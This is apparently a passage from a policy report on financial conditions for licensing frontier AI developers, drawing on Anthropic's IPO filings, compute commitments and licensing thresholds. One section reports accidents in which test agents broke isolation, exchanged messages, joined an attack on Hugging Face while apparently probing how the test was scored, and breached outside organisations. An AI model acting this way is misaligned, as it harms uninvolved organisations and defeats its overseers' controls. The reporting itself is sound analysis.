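|---|---|
| Net result, after every accounting charge | −80.7 |
| Operating result, from running the business | −0.7 |
| Adjusted operating result, without share pay and non-cash charitable contributions | +1.6 |
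| Cash flow from operations | +3.9 |

The net loss is one of the largest any company has reported for half a year. About $72.4 billion of it was a non-cash charge from a rise in the recorded value of convertible notes and similar instruments, and another $0.7 billion was the operating loss. A supervisor would want to know what caused the remaining $7.6 billion or so.

Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $17.0 billion in the third, but quarterly growth slowed from 144 percent to 47 percent. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, attributes about $600 million of lost revenue to price cuts and discounts. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed on short-term computing and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching its employees' charitable donations.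 The interim figures for 2026 are unaudited, although investors can sue a company that misstates them in a prospectus.

Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and equivalents on 30 June, plus $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. The company had raised $141.1 billion since its founding. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) calculates that only two companies outside banking, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, held more cash. Anthropic's liquidity was $146.6 billion by 30 September, but that figure includes an unused credit line, so it isn't directly comparable with June's.

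Anthropic's initial public offering, priced at $83 a share on 18 November, raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic itself sold about $79.4 billion of the shares and existing holders sold the rest, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic closes its first session at $97.17*. Seven industrial partners, including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, also agreed to buy $26 billion of non-voting shares. If both sales settled as planned, the company received about $105 billion before fees. Some of the buyers will get part of this money back when Anthropic pays them for chips and computing.

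### How much Anthropic has promised to spend

Published totals for Anthropic's commitments range from about $518 billion to $900.9 billion, partly because they date from different times. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) traces the $518 billion to a Reuters report of 29 September, which used an earlier confidential draft and covered about a decade. By mid-October a newer draft showed more than $600 billion, with up to $150 billion more under negotiation, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Updated S-1* (2026).

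The public filing of 26 October left the total for Anthropic's compute commitments blank, so journalists added up the contracts themselves and counted different things. The figure in Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) combines $417 billion of signed agreements with $125 billion to $150 billion of capacity reserved for 2028 to 2031, according to a summary by UA.News, *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (2026). Kahn counted at least $475 billion in cloud purchases, or up to $750 billion with leases on chips. MarketWatch reached $807 billion by including spending that was possible but not promised, and Tom's Hardware calculated roughly $800 billion.

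Anthropic's amended filing of 2 November supplied the total it had previously left blank. It gave $895.4 billion for purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, including contracts signed after 30 September. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that the amendment of 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion. This is the best figure to use because it is the company's own and the most recent. It covers more contracts than the $518 billion figure and runs to 2045, so it is not a correction of that figure.

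Anthropic must pay $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) puts the amount due before the end of 2030 at $451.6 billion. If the first sum is part of the second, about $381 billion falls due in the 39 months after September 2027, or some $117 billion a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, is $68 billion. It can pay for the first year from revenue and savings, but for the later years it needs far more customers or investors. Understanding AI concludes that annual revenue has to reach the hundreds of billions, which it would do comfortably if growth continued but not if the market became saturated.

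| Supplier | Commitment | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Google | About $121.3 billion | To July 2033 |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | To May 2033 |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 |

IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Files for IPO at up to $2 Trillion Valuation* (2026) gives the end dates for Google and Microsoft. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) gives the terms for Amazon and SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX.

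These contracts differ in how firmly they bind. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion in total as they deliver computing capacity, whether or not it uses that capacity. Commitments like these make a pause in training expensive. The SpaceXAI arrangements may be looser. They will cost Anthropic about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, which it expected in December 2026. But *Meet the father of Claude*, from the investor site inter.capital, reports that the original contract of May 2026, then worth $1.25 billion a month, let either side leave on 90 days' notice. The two companies have since amended the terms. If the exit clause survived, the firm obligation is closer to $9 billion than to the headline total of $120 billion. A licensing authority would have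 to read the contracts to find out.

### OpenAI's figures

No comparable accounts exist for OpenAI, Anthropic's largest stand-alone rival. OpenAI has confidentially filed a draft prospectus but now expects to list in 2027. Mint reports that OpenAI's losses grew in the second quarter of 2026, and Business Today cites unnamed people who say the company is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Neither report gives audited figures.

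Press reports put OpenAI's revenue at about $4.3 billion in the first half of 2025 and its cash use at about $2.5 billion. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that it had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Early in 2026 the press reported a target of spending about $600 billion on computing by 2030. All of these figures are unaudited reports or claims, and OpenAI has grown a great deal since 2025. The two spending totals also cover different periods, and nobody outside the company can check how much of either is a binding contract. Anthropic's commitments were equally hard to determine until it had to file them. This is a practical reason to make disclosure the first financial condition, before any minimum.

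### A bank, an insurer and a developer

The banking and insurance rules rest on particular kinds of income, assets and debts. A stand-alone developer has different ones.

| | Bank | Insurer | Stand-alone developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Source of income** | Interest on loans, and fees | Premiums and investment returns | Payments for use, subscriptions, resale through cloud companies |
| **Main assets** | Loans, government bonds, cash | Bonds and other investments | Investors' cash, and leased or owned chips; the model itself mostly doesn't appear |
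| **Main liabilities** | Deposits | Claims it expects to pay | Leases, unpaid bills, and convertible notes until they convert; most purchase commitments don't appear |
| **Who can withdraw money, and how fast** | Depositors, within hours | Policyholders, mostly after an insured event | Customers can stop paying within days or weeks, but few can reclaim what they have paid |
| **What a loss looks like** | Borrowers default, or bonds fall in value | Claims exceed reserves | Idle computing capacity, falling prices, a better rival model, or one very large damages claim |
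| **How much history exists** | Decades of records on millions of loans | Decades of claims | Anthropic's revenue for 2023 to 2025 came to $5.0 billion in all |

The history figure comes from Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026). Anthropic took in more than twice that amount in the second quarter of 2026 alone, so almost all of its revenue record comes from a single year of rapid growth. That record includes no downturn from which to estimate how fast customers leave.

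The withdrawal row shows that banks and developers face different liquidity risks. The 30-day test for banks assumes that a share of deposits runs out, because a bank knows roughly what its borrowers owe it each month but not when its depositors will leave. A developer knows what it owes its suppliers for years ahead but not what its customers will pay, so its test would have to assume that a share of revenue stops. The test would also need to cover much more than 30 days, because Anthropic's heaviest payments begin more than a year out.

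Standard accounts also omit much of what such a test is meant to measure. Accountants generally record a purchase when the supplier delivers, so most of the $900.9 billion is absent from Anthropic's liabilities. Bank capital rules cover some off-balance-sheet promises, but mainly promises to lend or to guarantee someone else's debt. They also give cash a risk weight of zero. A regulator that copied the bank formula would therefore require no capital against Anthropic's $112.4 billion of cash, and would largely miss the contracts on which that cash will be spent.

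### How convertible notes distort the accounts

The same formula could also fail a developer that was doing well, because of how accountants treat convertible notes. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. Young companies like to borrow this way because it lets them put off agreeing on what their shares are worth. Amazon, for example, put $8.0 billion into Anthropic's notes between 2023 and 2025, and these are now turning into non-voting preferred shares, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

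A convertible note is a debt until it is exchanged for shares. If a company records such notes at their current value, a rise in its share price makes the notes worth more, and the company must report a larger debt and a matching loss. An imaginary developer has assets of 50, ordinary debts of 15, and a further 20 borrowed through notes that convert into 2 percent of the company, which investors value at 1,000. Investors then raise their valuation to 3,000, and the holders later convert.

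| | Before | Valuation triples | After conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Ordinary debts | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Convertible notes | 20 | 60 | 0 |
| **Capital** | **15** | **−25** | **35** |

In the middle column, the developer reports a loss of 40 because investors now value it more highly, and the loss makes it insolvent on paper. It has paid out no cash, and its suppliers are as safe as before. Conversion then removes the debt and leaves capital 20 higher than at the start, which is the amount the lenders put in.

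The accounting rule is sound because the existing owners have promised shares now worth 60 in return for a loan of 20, and the difference is a real cost to them. But the people a financial condition is meant to protect do not bear that cost. The developer has the same assets in all three columns, and an accident victim with a claim against it would compete with fewer creditors in the last.

The effect is large in Anthropic's accounts. Its net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104 billion, of which about $94.3 billion came from the rising value of notes and similar instruments. A bank examiner who went by the net result would give Anthropic the worst earnings rating, a 5, even though its operations brought in cash during that period and investors were eager to supply more. Mowshowitz goes further and treats the notes as effectively already converted.

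The error reverses when a developer is in trouble. Suppose a serious accident cuts the imaginary developer's valuation from 3,000 back to 1,000 before the holders have converted their notes. The value of the notes falls from 60 to 20, and the developer reports a profit of 40 in its worst quarter. A rule that required a profit, or minimum capital measured this way, would be easier to meet just as the victims were filing their claims.

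Banks had a similar problem during and after the 2008 crisis, when several reported gains because doubts about their survival had lowered the market value of their debts. Basel III excludes from a bank's capital any gains and losses caused by changes in its own creditworthiness, but the same wording would not cover notes whose value follows a share price. A rule for developers could instead exclude all changes in the value of instruments that convert into the developer's own shares. Notes that must convert will absorb losses as shares do, which is a reason to count them as capital. If holders can still ask for cash, the regulator should treat the notes as debt for at least the amount the developer would have to repay, because holders are most likely to want cash when the shares have collapsed.

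A test based on operating cash flow instead of net profit would avoid the revaluation problem, but it could miss payments for leased equipment. Under American accounting rules, a company that rents equipment on terms close to a purchase records most of each payment as debt repayment, outside its operating cash flow. Anthropic is moving towards dedicated equipment under leases worth $125.2 billion before interest. If those leases fall into this category, its operating cash flow could improve even as it paid its suppliers more.

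## How a frontier AI developer could fail and who would lose

A bank fails when its depositors want their money back faster than it can raise cash, or when its assets turn out to be worth less than its debts. One often causes the other. Continental Illinois, then one of the ten largest American banks, bought about $1 billion of oil and gas loans from a small Oklahoma bank. Many of the loans went bad, and in May 1984 its large foreign depositors began withdrawing billions. Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023 after losses that came from a fall in bond prices instead of bad loans.

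Insurers usually fail more slowly. Australia's HIH Insurance set aside too little for claims on policies it had sold years earlier, and collapsed in 2001 owing up to A$5.3 billion more than it owned. An insurer with sensible reserves can also fail when many claims arrive together, as about a dozen did after Hurricane Andrew hit Florida in 1992.

A frontier AI developer could fail if its investors, customers or staff left, or if a government stopped it from selling its product. Unlike a bank, it has no depositors who could withdraw its funds in a day. Its model weights would still exist after it failed.

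### When investors stop funding

Suppose a developer has $24 billion in cash, spends $2 billion a month more than it earns, and raises new money once a year. A rival releases a better model, and investors decide to wait. The developer could halt training, which would cut its monthly loss to $0.5 billion. If it does so at once, its cash lasts four years. If it first waits six months for investors to return, the remaining cash lasts two years, and if it waits nine months, only one. These figures assume that customers stay, but more of them will leave as the model ages.

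If a frontier AI developer fails, investors bear most of the loss, and they chose the risk. Suppliers may lose some unpaid bills. Customers could move to another model if they had a few months' notice, but the developer has a reason not to warn them, because they would leave. Outsiders are at risk if the developer cuts spending on security and testing while it looks for a buyer.

So far, AI developers that ran short of money or prospects have mostly found a buyer of some kind. Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion in June 2023 to build a chatbot called Pi. Nine months later, Microsoft hired its founders and most of its staff, and reportedly paid about $650 million, chiefly for a licence to its models. Inflection's investors made a small profit. Pi stayed online, but Inflection limited free use and turned to selling software to businesses. Google made a similar deal with Character.AI in August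 2024, reportedly for $2.7 billion. Character.AI kept its chatbots running but stopped training its own large models. xAI, which was reportedly spending about $1 billion a month in 2025, became part of SpaceX in February 2026.

These cases are mildly reassuring for customers, but less so for anyone with a claim for damages. In the Inflection and Character.AI deals, the buyer hired the staff and licensed the technology, but left the obligations with the original company. In October 2024, two months after Google's deal with Character.AI, a mother sued both companies over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to Character.AI's chatbots. According to press reports, the companies agreed in January 2026 to settle with her and other families. If a buyer can keep out of such a case, the victims may be left suing a company that has lost its best people and passed much of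 the buyer's payment to shareholders.

Staff can also leave a developer almost as fast as depositors leave a bank. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened within three days to follow him to Microsoft. The board reinstated him, so it is unknown how many would have left.

Builder.ai had no such rescue. The London company sold apps that it said AI helped to build, but it did not train frontier models. In 2025 it sharply lowered its reported sales, and a lender, Viola Credit, took about $37 million from its bank accounts. The company could no longer pay its staff and entered insolvency in May, reportedly owing Amazon about $85 million and Microsoft about $30 million. Customers whose apps it ran had to find other suppliers. A lender with a contractual right to a developer's cash can therefore drain it as quickly as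 a bank run, so an authority would need to know which lenders have such rights.

### When revenue falls short of purchase commitments

A developer that has signed purchase commitments for computing capacity must pay for it even if it loses customers, whereas a shop could order less stock. The hypothetical developer below planned for a small profit.

| | As planned | Revenue 30 percent lower |
|---|---|---|
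| Revenue | 130 | 91 |
| Committed computing | 100 | 100 |
| Other costs | 20 | 20 |
| **Result** | **+10** | **−29** |

The developer could rent out the capacity it no longer needs. If it rents out a quarter of its capacity at half of what it pays, it recovers 12.5 a year and still loses 16.5. Half price may be optimistic, since a fall in demand would probably leave other developers with spare capacity too.

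Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, came close to this kind of failure in 2024. According to press reports, it owed cloud companies and other suppliers about $100 million. They forgave the debt and released it from $300 million of future spending commitments, and new investors put in about $80 million. Suppliers could absorb that loss. Anthropic's commitments of $900.9 billion are about 3,000 times the $300 million of commitments that Stability's suppliers gave up, and some of Anthropic's suppliers have relied on such contracts to borrow money.

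If negotiations fail, an American bankruptcy court can let a company abandon a contract it cannot afford. The supplier then has a claim for its losses, which normally ranks equally with the claims of other unsecured creditors, including accident victims. Suppose assets of 20 remain after secured lenders are paid, and victims are owed 25. The victims would receive all 20 if they were the only other creditors, but only about 2 if a supplier also claimed 200 for an abandoned contract. An authority that ignored these contracts when setting a minimum capital requirement would greatly overestimate what victims could collect.

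### When a cheaper model takes the price away

Some developers publish their weights, so any company with enough chips can run the model and sell access to it. Competition between those companies pushes the price towards the cost of computing. A developer whose model is only slightly better has to cut its price too.

When a developer cuts its prices, the money it has left after serving customers falls by a larger percentage than the prices do. Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying to serve its customers. If it halved its prices and usage stayed the same, usage that had brought in a dollar would bring in 50 cents and still cost 15 cents to serve, leaving 35 cents. Anthropic would then need about 2.4 times as much usage to have the same amount left for training, staff and purchase commitments.

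Investors took this possibility seriously in summer 2026, when AI-related shares fell after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which Claims Journal described as a rival to more expensive systems from OpenAI and Anthropic. In January 2025, another Chinese model, DeepSeek's R1, had helped cut Nvidia's market value by almost $600 billion in one day. Anthropic's revenue has since grown many times over, so a good open-weight model does not by itself take the leading developers' customers. Many businesses evidently pay more for the best model available. The danger is greater for a developer in second or third place, and for any developer that has committed to computing capacity on the assumption that prices will hold.

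When a developer loses out to cheaper competitors, its investors and lenders lose money, while customers pay less and can switch to another developer. There is little reason for a licence to prevent this. The authority would be concerned with whether the losing developer could still afford to look after the models it had already trained.

### When a government suspends the product

In summer 2026 the US government imposed export controls that blocked foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic temporarily disabled both models for everyone, possibly because a developer cannot easily tell which of an American customer's employees are foreign. Claims Journal reports that OpenAI changed its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it, and that both companies considered the interventions excessive for the safety problems officials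 had found.

A suspension harms a developer's finances faster than a loss of investor confidence does. Customers who pay for what they use stop paying on the day the service stops, while the bills for computing capacity continue. Some customers move to a rival, and not all of them return. Businesses that depend on the model lose the service even if the developer is solvent.

Anthropic came through this suspension easily. Its revenue rose by 47 percent in the following quarter, and it had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. A longer suspension, or the same one at a smaller developer, could have been harder to withstand.

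Its dispute with the Pentagon has lasted longer. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products because the company would not allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but that an appeal panel upheld the label in September. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and has warned investors that customers might delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection whatever the courts decide.

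A licensing authority could also cut off a developer's income by suspending its licence for a breach of the safety conditions. If the developer could not survive three months without sales, officials might hesitate to enforce the safety rule, knowing that a suspension might bankrupt the developer and cut off its customers. Safety rules are therefore easier to enforce against a developer with enough cash to survive a suspension.

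### When an accident brings damages or a ban

Two developers had accidents in 2026 in which their models entered other organisations' computer systems. OpenAI was testing how well its agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, could attack computers. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. But METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

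Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had entered the systems of three real organisations during badly configured security tests. The earliest incident was in April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library and that it ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

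The published findings give the numbers of agents, messages and affected systems but don't estimate the damage in money. It was probably far below the $1 billion that several state laws use as a threshold for catastrophe. OpenAI's clearest loss was time. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company paused some of the training for its latest models for two weeks. These accidents are therefore weak evidence of whether a developer could pay for a large one, though they show that agents can harm an organisation that has not agreed to take part in a test.

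In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. This is the largest known payment by an AI developer to outsiders, and it did not result from an accident. Anthropic could afford it because it had just raised $13 billion.

After a serious accident, a government would probably order a halt within days, but courts take years to award damages, and by then the developer may have spent its money or sold its best assets. The California utility PG&E, by comparison, kept supplying electricity after it filed for bankruptcy in January 2019, when it expected to owe more than $30 billion for wildfires that its equipment had helped to start. It settled with the victims for $13.5 billion, half of it in its own shares, so their compensation depended partly on how well the company did afterwards. PG&E could offer its shares because it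 was a monopoly whose customers had to stay. The shares of a developer under a ban might be worth very little.

Insurance may not cover the losses from a catastrophic AI accident, in which case the victims could lose the most. Anthropic told investors that a single insurer, and potentially the whole industry, might lack the capacity to cover such an accident. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company is also unsure whether insurers have the expertise.

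### What happens to the weights

A developer's model weights can remain useful or dangerous for years after it closes, whereas a closed bank's loans are transferred to another bank or repaid. A bankruptcy trustee has a duty to get a good price for the creditors, and the weights may be the most valuable asset left to sell, but the highest bidder may not be the most careful. Until the sale, someone has to pay the staff who protect the weights from theft.

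Customers of a closed model can't keep using it unless someone continues to run it. A cloud company that already sells access to the model might be able to run it for a while, if its contract allowed it. Published weights can remain available without the developer's help, and anyone could still download Stable Diffusion throughout Stability AI's crisis. But nobody can recall published weights, and a failed developer would have no staff to warn users about a newly discovered danger.

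### How far the debt has spread

Much of the borrowing that depends on developers is in other companies' accounts. A developer commits to buy computing from a cloud company, which commits to rent a data centre, and the data centre's owner borrows against the rent. *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a $27 billion data centre that Meta is building in Louisiana using this method. The investment firm Blue Owl Capital owned 80 percent of the joint venture behind it, and this arrangement kept the full debt off Meta's balance sheet. As with purchase commitments, American accounting rules keep a lease off a company's balance sheet until the company can use the asset.

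The European Central Bank (ECB) estimated that eight technology companies, including Anthropic but not OpenAI, had more than $4 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments in the second quarter of 2026. The US Federal Reserve counted more than $3 trillion at seven companies. Protos' *ECB finds $4.5 trillion in hidden AI debt* divides the Federal Reserve's figure into more than $1 trillion of leases that have not started and more than $2 trillion of guarantees and contracts under which the buyer must pay whether or not it uses the capacity.

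Neither total is an estimate of what lenders could lose. If a developer promises a cloud company $10 billion, and the cloud company promises a data centre owner $8 billion, the commitments add up to $18 billion, although the same customers' money is meant to pay for both. Some of the data centres would also find other tenants. But because the commitments depend on each other, one developer's failure can cause losses for lenders that have never dealt with it. Protos gives the example of Oracle's $300 billion contract with OpenAI. Companies use contracts of this type as collateral for loans.

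The lenders include banks, bond investors and private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly to companies. In *After the AI Crash*, a paper from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, Ramzanali (2026) points out that much of the money in private credit comes from pension funds, life insurance and retirement accounts. Many of the people who would lose money therefore don't know they have lent to the AI industry.

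The direct exposure of European banks is small. By June 2026, euro area banks had committed €24.3 billion to 165 large companies in the AI supply chain and their subsidiaries, including €11 billion that borrowers had not yet used, according to UA.News' *ECB warns of AI borrowing and public debt risks in euro area*. ECB vice-president Boris Vujčić wrote in the bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that banks were not materially exposed to a fall in AI-related assets, but could suffer through their links with other financial firms. Financial Times' *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system* reports that direct losses were limited in the ECB's simulation of a severe shock to private credit, and that insurers and pension funds would lose more as the prices of other loans, bonds and shares fell.

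Lenders also face the problem that chips lose their value before the loans end. Realtid's *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk* reports the ECB's finding that much of the debt runs longer than the economic life of the equipment it pays for. If a company repays a loan of 100 in equal parts over ten years and the chips are nearly worthless after five, the lender is still owed 50 and has almost nothing to seize.

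Ramzanali expects that a bust would either stay mostly within the technology industry, as the dotcom crash of 2000 did, or spread through the credit markets, as the housing crash of 2008 did. He argues that the companies own parts of each other and have borrowed in ways outsiders can't easily see, so a problem at one could quickly reach the others. He cites an estimate by J.P. Morgan analysts that the industry needs $650 billion of revenue a year to justify its planned investment.

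Some of his evidence has become outdated since March 2026. He compared trillions of dollars of investment with 2025 revenue of $13 billion at OpenAI and $4 billion at Anthropic, and reported that Anthropic expected its first small profit no sooner than 2029. Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, and its third-quarter revenue is equivalent to $68 billion a year, though that is still only about a tenth of the J.P. Morgan figure. ECB economists think the boom could leave excess capacity and bad loans even if AI transforms the world economy, according to Infobae's *El BCE ve "paralelismos" entre el auge del endeudamiento de la IA* (2026).

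### What the Warren bill would make lenders disclose

Nobody outside the companies can trace most of these debts from lender to developer. In June 2026 Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Bubble Transparency Act* (2026) to change that. They complained of "shadowy forms of debt and balance sheet magic" in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren and Blumenthal Introduce the AI Bubble Transparency Act* (2026).

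The proposed *AI Bubble Transparency Act* would give the Office of Financial Research, a part of the US Treasury that collects data on financial risks, 180 days to order financial companies to report their exposure to the AI industry. The AI businesses it covers include chip makers, data centres, cloud companies and model developers. For each loan or bond, a lender would report the borrower, the amount, the interest rate, the term and the collateral. It would also report the borrower's revenue, net income and total debts, including those off the balance sheet. Companies would report similar details for shareholdings. The office could exempt banks with less than $10 billion in assets, and financial companies with less than $500 million of exposure to AI.

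Within a year of the bill becoming law, the heads of the Senate and House committees that oversee finance would receive the unredacted data. The public would get a report on how large and interconnected the exposures were, and how a collapse in AI investments could threaten the financial system. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, which brings together the main US financial regulators, would then recommend policies to its members and to Congress.

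These reports would help a licensing authority see who had lent to a developer and on what security, but they would be a poor substitute for the developer's own disclosure. Only financial companies would have to report, so a cloud company owed $100 billion under a purchase commitment would not, and the commitment would appear only if a lender included it among the developer's debts. The bill also sets no schedule for repeating the reports, and one set of figures would soon be out of date. According to Protos, the ECB's count of commitments was 287 percent higher than in 2025. The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee and will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

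## Deciding who needs the licence and who grants it

Before an authority can assess a developer's finances, a law has to specify which developers must apply for a licence and which authority receives their applications. Current laws and bills classify developers by their training computation, revenue, and research spending. American state laws rely heavily on revenue, which misses the developers that would be least able to pay for damage.

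### Computation, revenue and spending

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* uses computation alone to decide who needs a training licence, and sets the threshold at 10^25 operations. This threshold is easy to apply before a run starts, because a developer has to book its chips in advance and so knows roughly how large the run will be. But companies far behind the leaders can now afford a run of that size. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second and might manage a third of that in training. About 3,500 of them could finish the run in 100 days, and renting them at an assumed $2.50 an hour each would cost around $21 million.

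ControlAI would also license data centres that can perform more than 10^17 operations a second, which takes only about 100 of the same chips. A data centre of that size would need over three years at full speed to complete 10^25 operations, so many licensed data centres would be too slow to host a covered run in practice. But their owners would have to check who rents the chips, which could help an authority find a developer training without a licence.

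California and New York impose their heaviest duties only on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York's RAISE Act adds the revenue of affiliates to the developer's own, where affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share its controlling owner (New York State Senate, *Definitions*, 2026).

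Spending is the newest measure. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) offers a sample clause that covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. A policy framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June combines the three measures. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and have annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion.

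The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill, would count a developer above 10^26 operations as large if it and its affiliates both had revenue of more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the previous 36 months. To count as very large, a developer would need more than $5 billion of revenue and $10 billion of spending. The official in charge could raise these thresholds but not lower them, even if dangerous models became much cheaper to train.

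The test for who needs a training licence must work before the training run starts. A revenue test can miss a new developer that sold nothing in the year measured, and the FRONTIER Act applies only once a developer has trained a frontier model or started to. Ball and Ramakrishnan's wording, which covers planned spending, avoids both problems.

### Five developers put to the tests

These imaginary developers show where the tests disagree.

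| Developer | Largest training run (operations) | Revenue a year | AI research spending a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone laboratory | 3 × 10^26 | $3 billion | $4 billion |
| Division of a large group | 3 × 10^26 | $200 billion for the group | $10 billion |
| Start-up without sales | 2 × 10^26 | None | $1.5 billion |
| Foreign open-weight developer | 5 × 10^25 | $200 million | $400 million |
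| Private university | 2 × 10^25 | $6 billion, mostly from fees and hospitals | $50 million |

| Developer | 10^25 operations alone | California and New York, top tier | FRONTIER Act, large tier | Anthropic's framework | Spending over $1 billion alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone laboratory | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Division of a large group | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Start-up without sales | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
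| Foreign open-weight developer | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Private university | Yes | No | No | No | No |

The start-up is the most important case for a financial condition. It has no income and spends $1.5 billion of its investors' money each year, so it could easily have nothing left by the time a court makes an award against it. Safe Superintelligence, founded in June 2024, reportedly raised about $3 billion in its first year without a product. Under the state laws and the FRONTIER Act, a developer like this would have some lighter duties, such as reporting serious incidents, but would stay out of the higher tiers because it had sold nothing. Changing "both" to "either" in the FRONTIER Act's test would bring it into the higher tiers.

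The tests cover the large group's division because they count affiliates. The FRONTIER Act's definition of an affiliate mentions only control "through an intermediary", so on a literal reading a laboratory that its parent owned directly might not count as an affiliate. New York's definition includes direct control. Neither definition makes the parent liable for the laboratory's debts. Shareholders normally lose no more than they invested, so a law could treat the division as part of a $200 billion group and still leave victims able to claim only against a subsidiary with few assets.

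Foreign developers are the hardest to regulate. No American authority can stop a training run in Beijing by refusing a licence, and nobody can recall weights that a developer has published. The authority has some influence over cloud companies that sell access to the model in the United States, and over chip exports. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the Commerce Department issued a rule on 16 November to address a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. Financial conditions would also be hard to enforce, since an American judgment may recover little from a company with no American assets. The authority could require developers to hold money in the United States as a condition of selling there, but a developer that gave its model away could ignore the requirement.

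The university's position depends on what counts as revenue. If it trained a model above 10^26 operations, New York would treat it as a large developer because the law counts all gross revenue, including hospital fees. Anthropic's framework counts only revenue from AI. New York's definitions cover only nongovernmental bodies, so they would exclude a state laboratory. Such a laboratory is unlikely to run out of money as a company might, but governments are immune from many damages claims, so people it harmed might still go uncompensated. Waiving that immunity would be more useful than imposing a capital requirement.

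Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, argues that the frontier has outgrown any single university and calls for a research commons with frontier-scale computing, funded by governments, philanthropists and companies. Such a commons might cross the licensing threshold even if none of its members had crossed it alone. The authority would then need one body to apply for the licence and a clear promise from the members about who would pay for damage.

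### Licensing the organisation or the model

Ball, a policy analyst who joined the White House science office after co-writing the paper, and Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argue for entity-based regulation. A law would apply to a company because of its characteristics, such as how much it spends, and would then cover its activities as a whole. They take the idea from American regulation of financial services and insurance. The law mostly regulates banks rather than their individual products, because those products change constantly and a failure in a bank's internal processes can make a safe product risky overnight. Drug law mostly regulates each product, because medicines change slowly and don't usually become more dangerous after they leave the factory.

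Their main objection to licensing individual models is that training computation has become a poor guide to what a model can do. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which performed better when it had more time to work on a question, and a smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming, though it almost certainly used less training computation than the threshold of 10^26 operations in a California bill that the governor vetoed that month.

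The operations used to train a model are hard to count. A developer may use one model to write training data for another, and lawmakers have to decide whether that computation counts. They also have to decide how to treat runs that crash and restart, and models that keep learning after release. Each state could answer these questions differently, developers could arrange their work to stay just below the threshold, and regulators would have to audit the training process to catch them. A spending threshold raises accounting questions too, but auditors are used to those.

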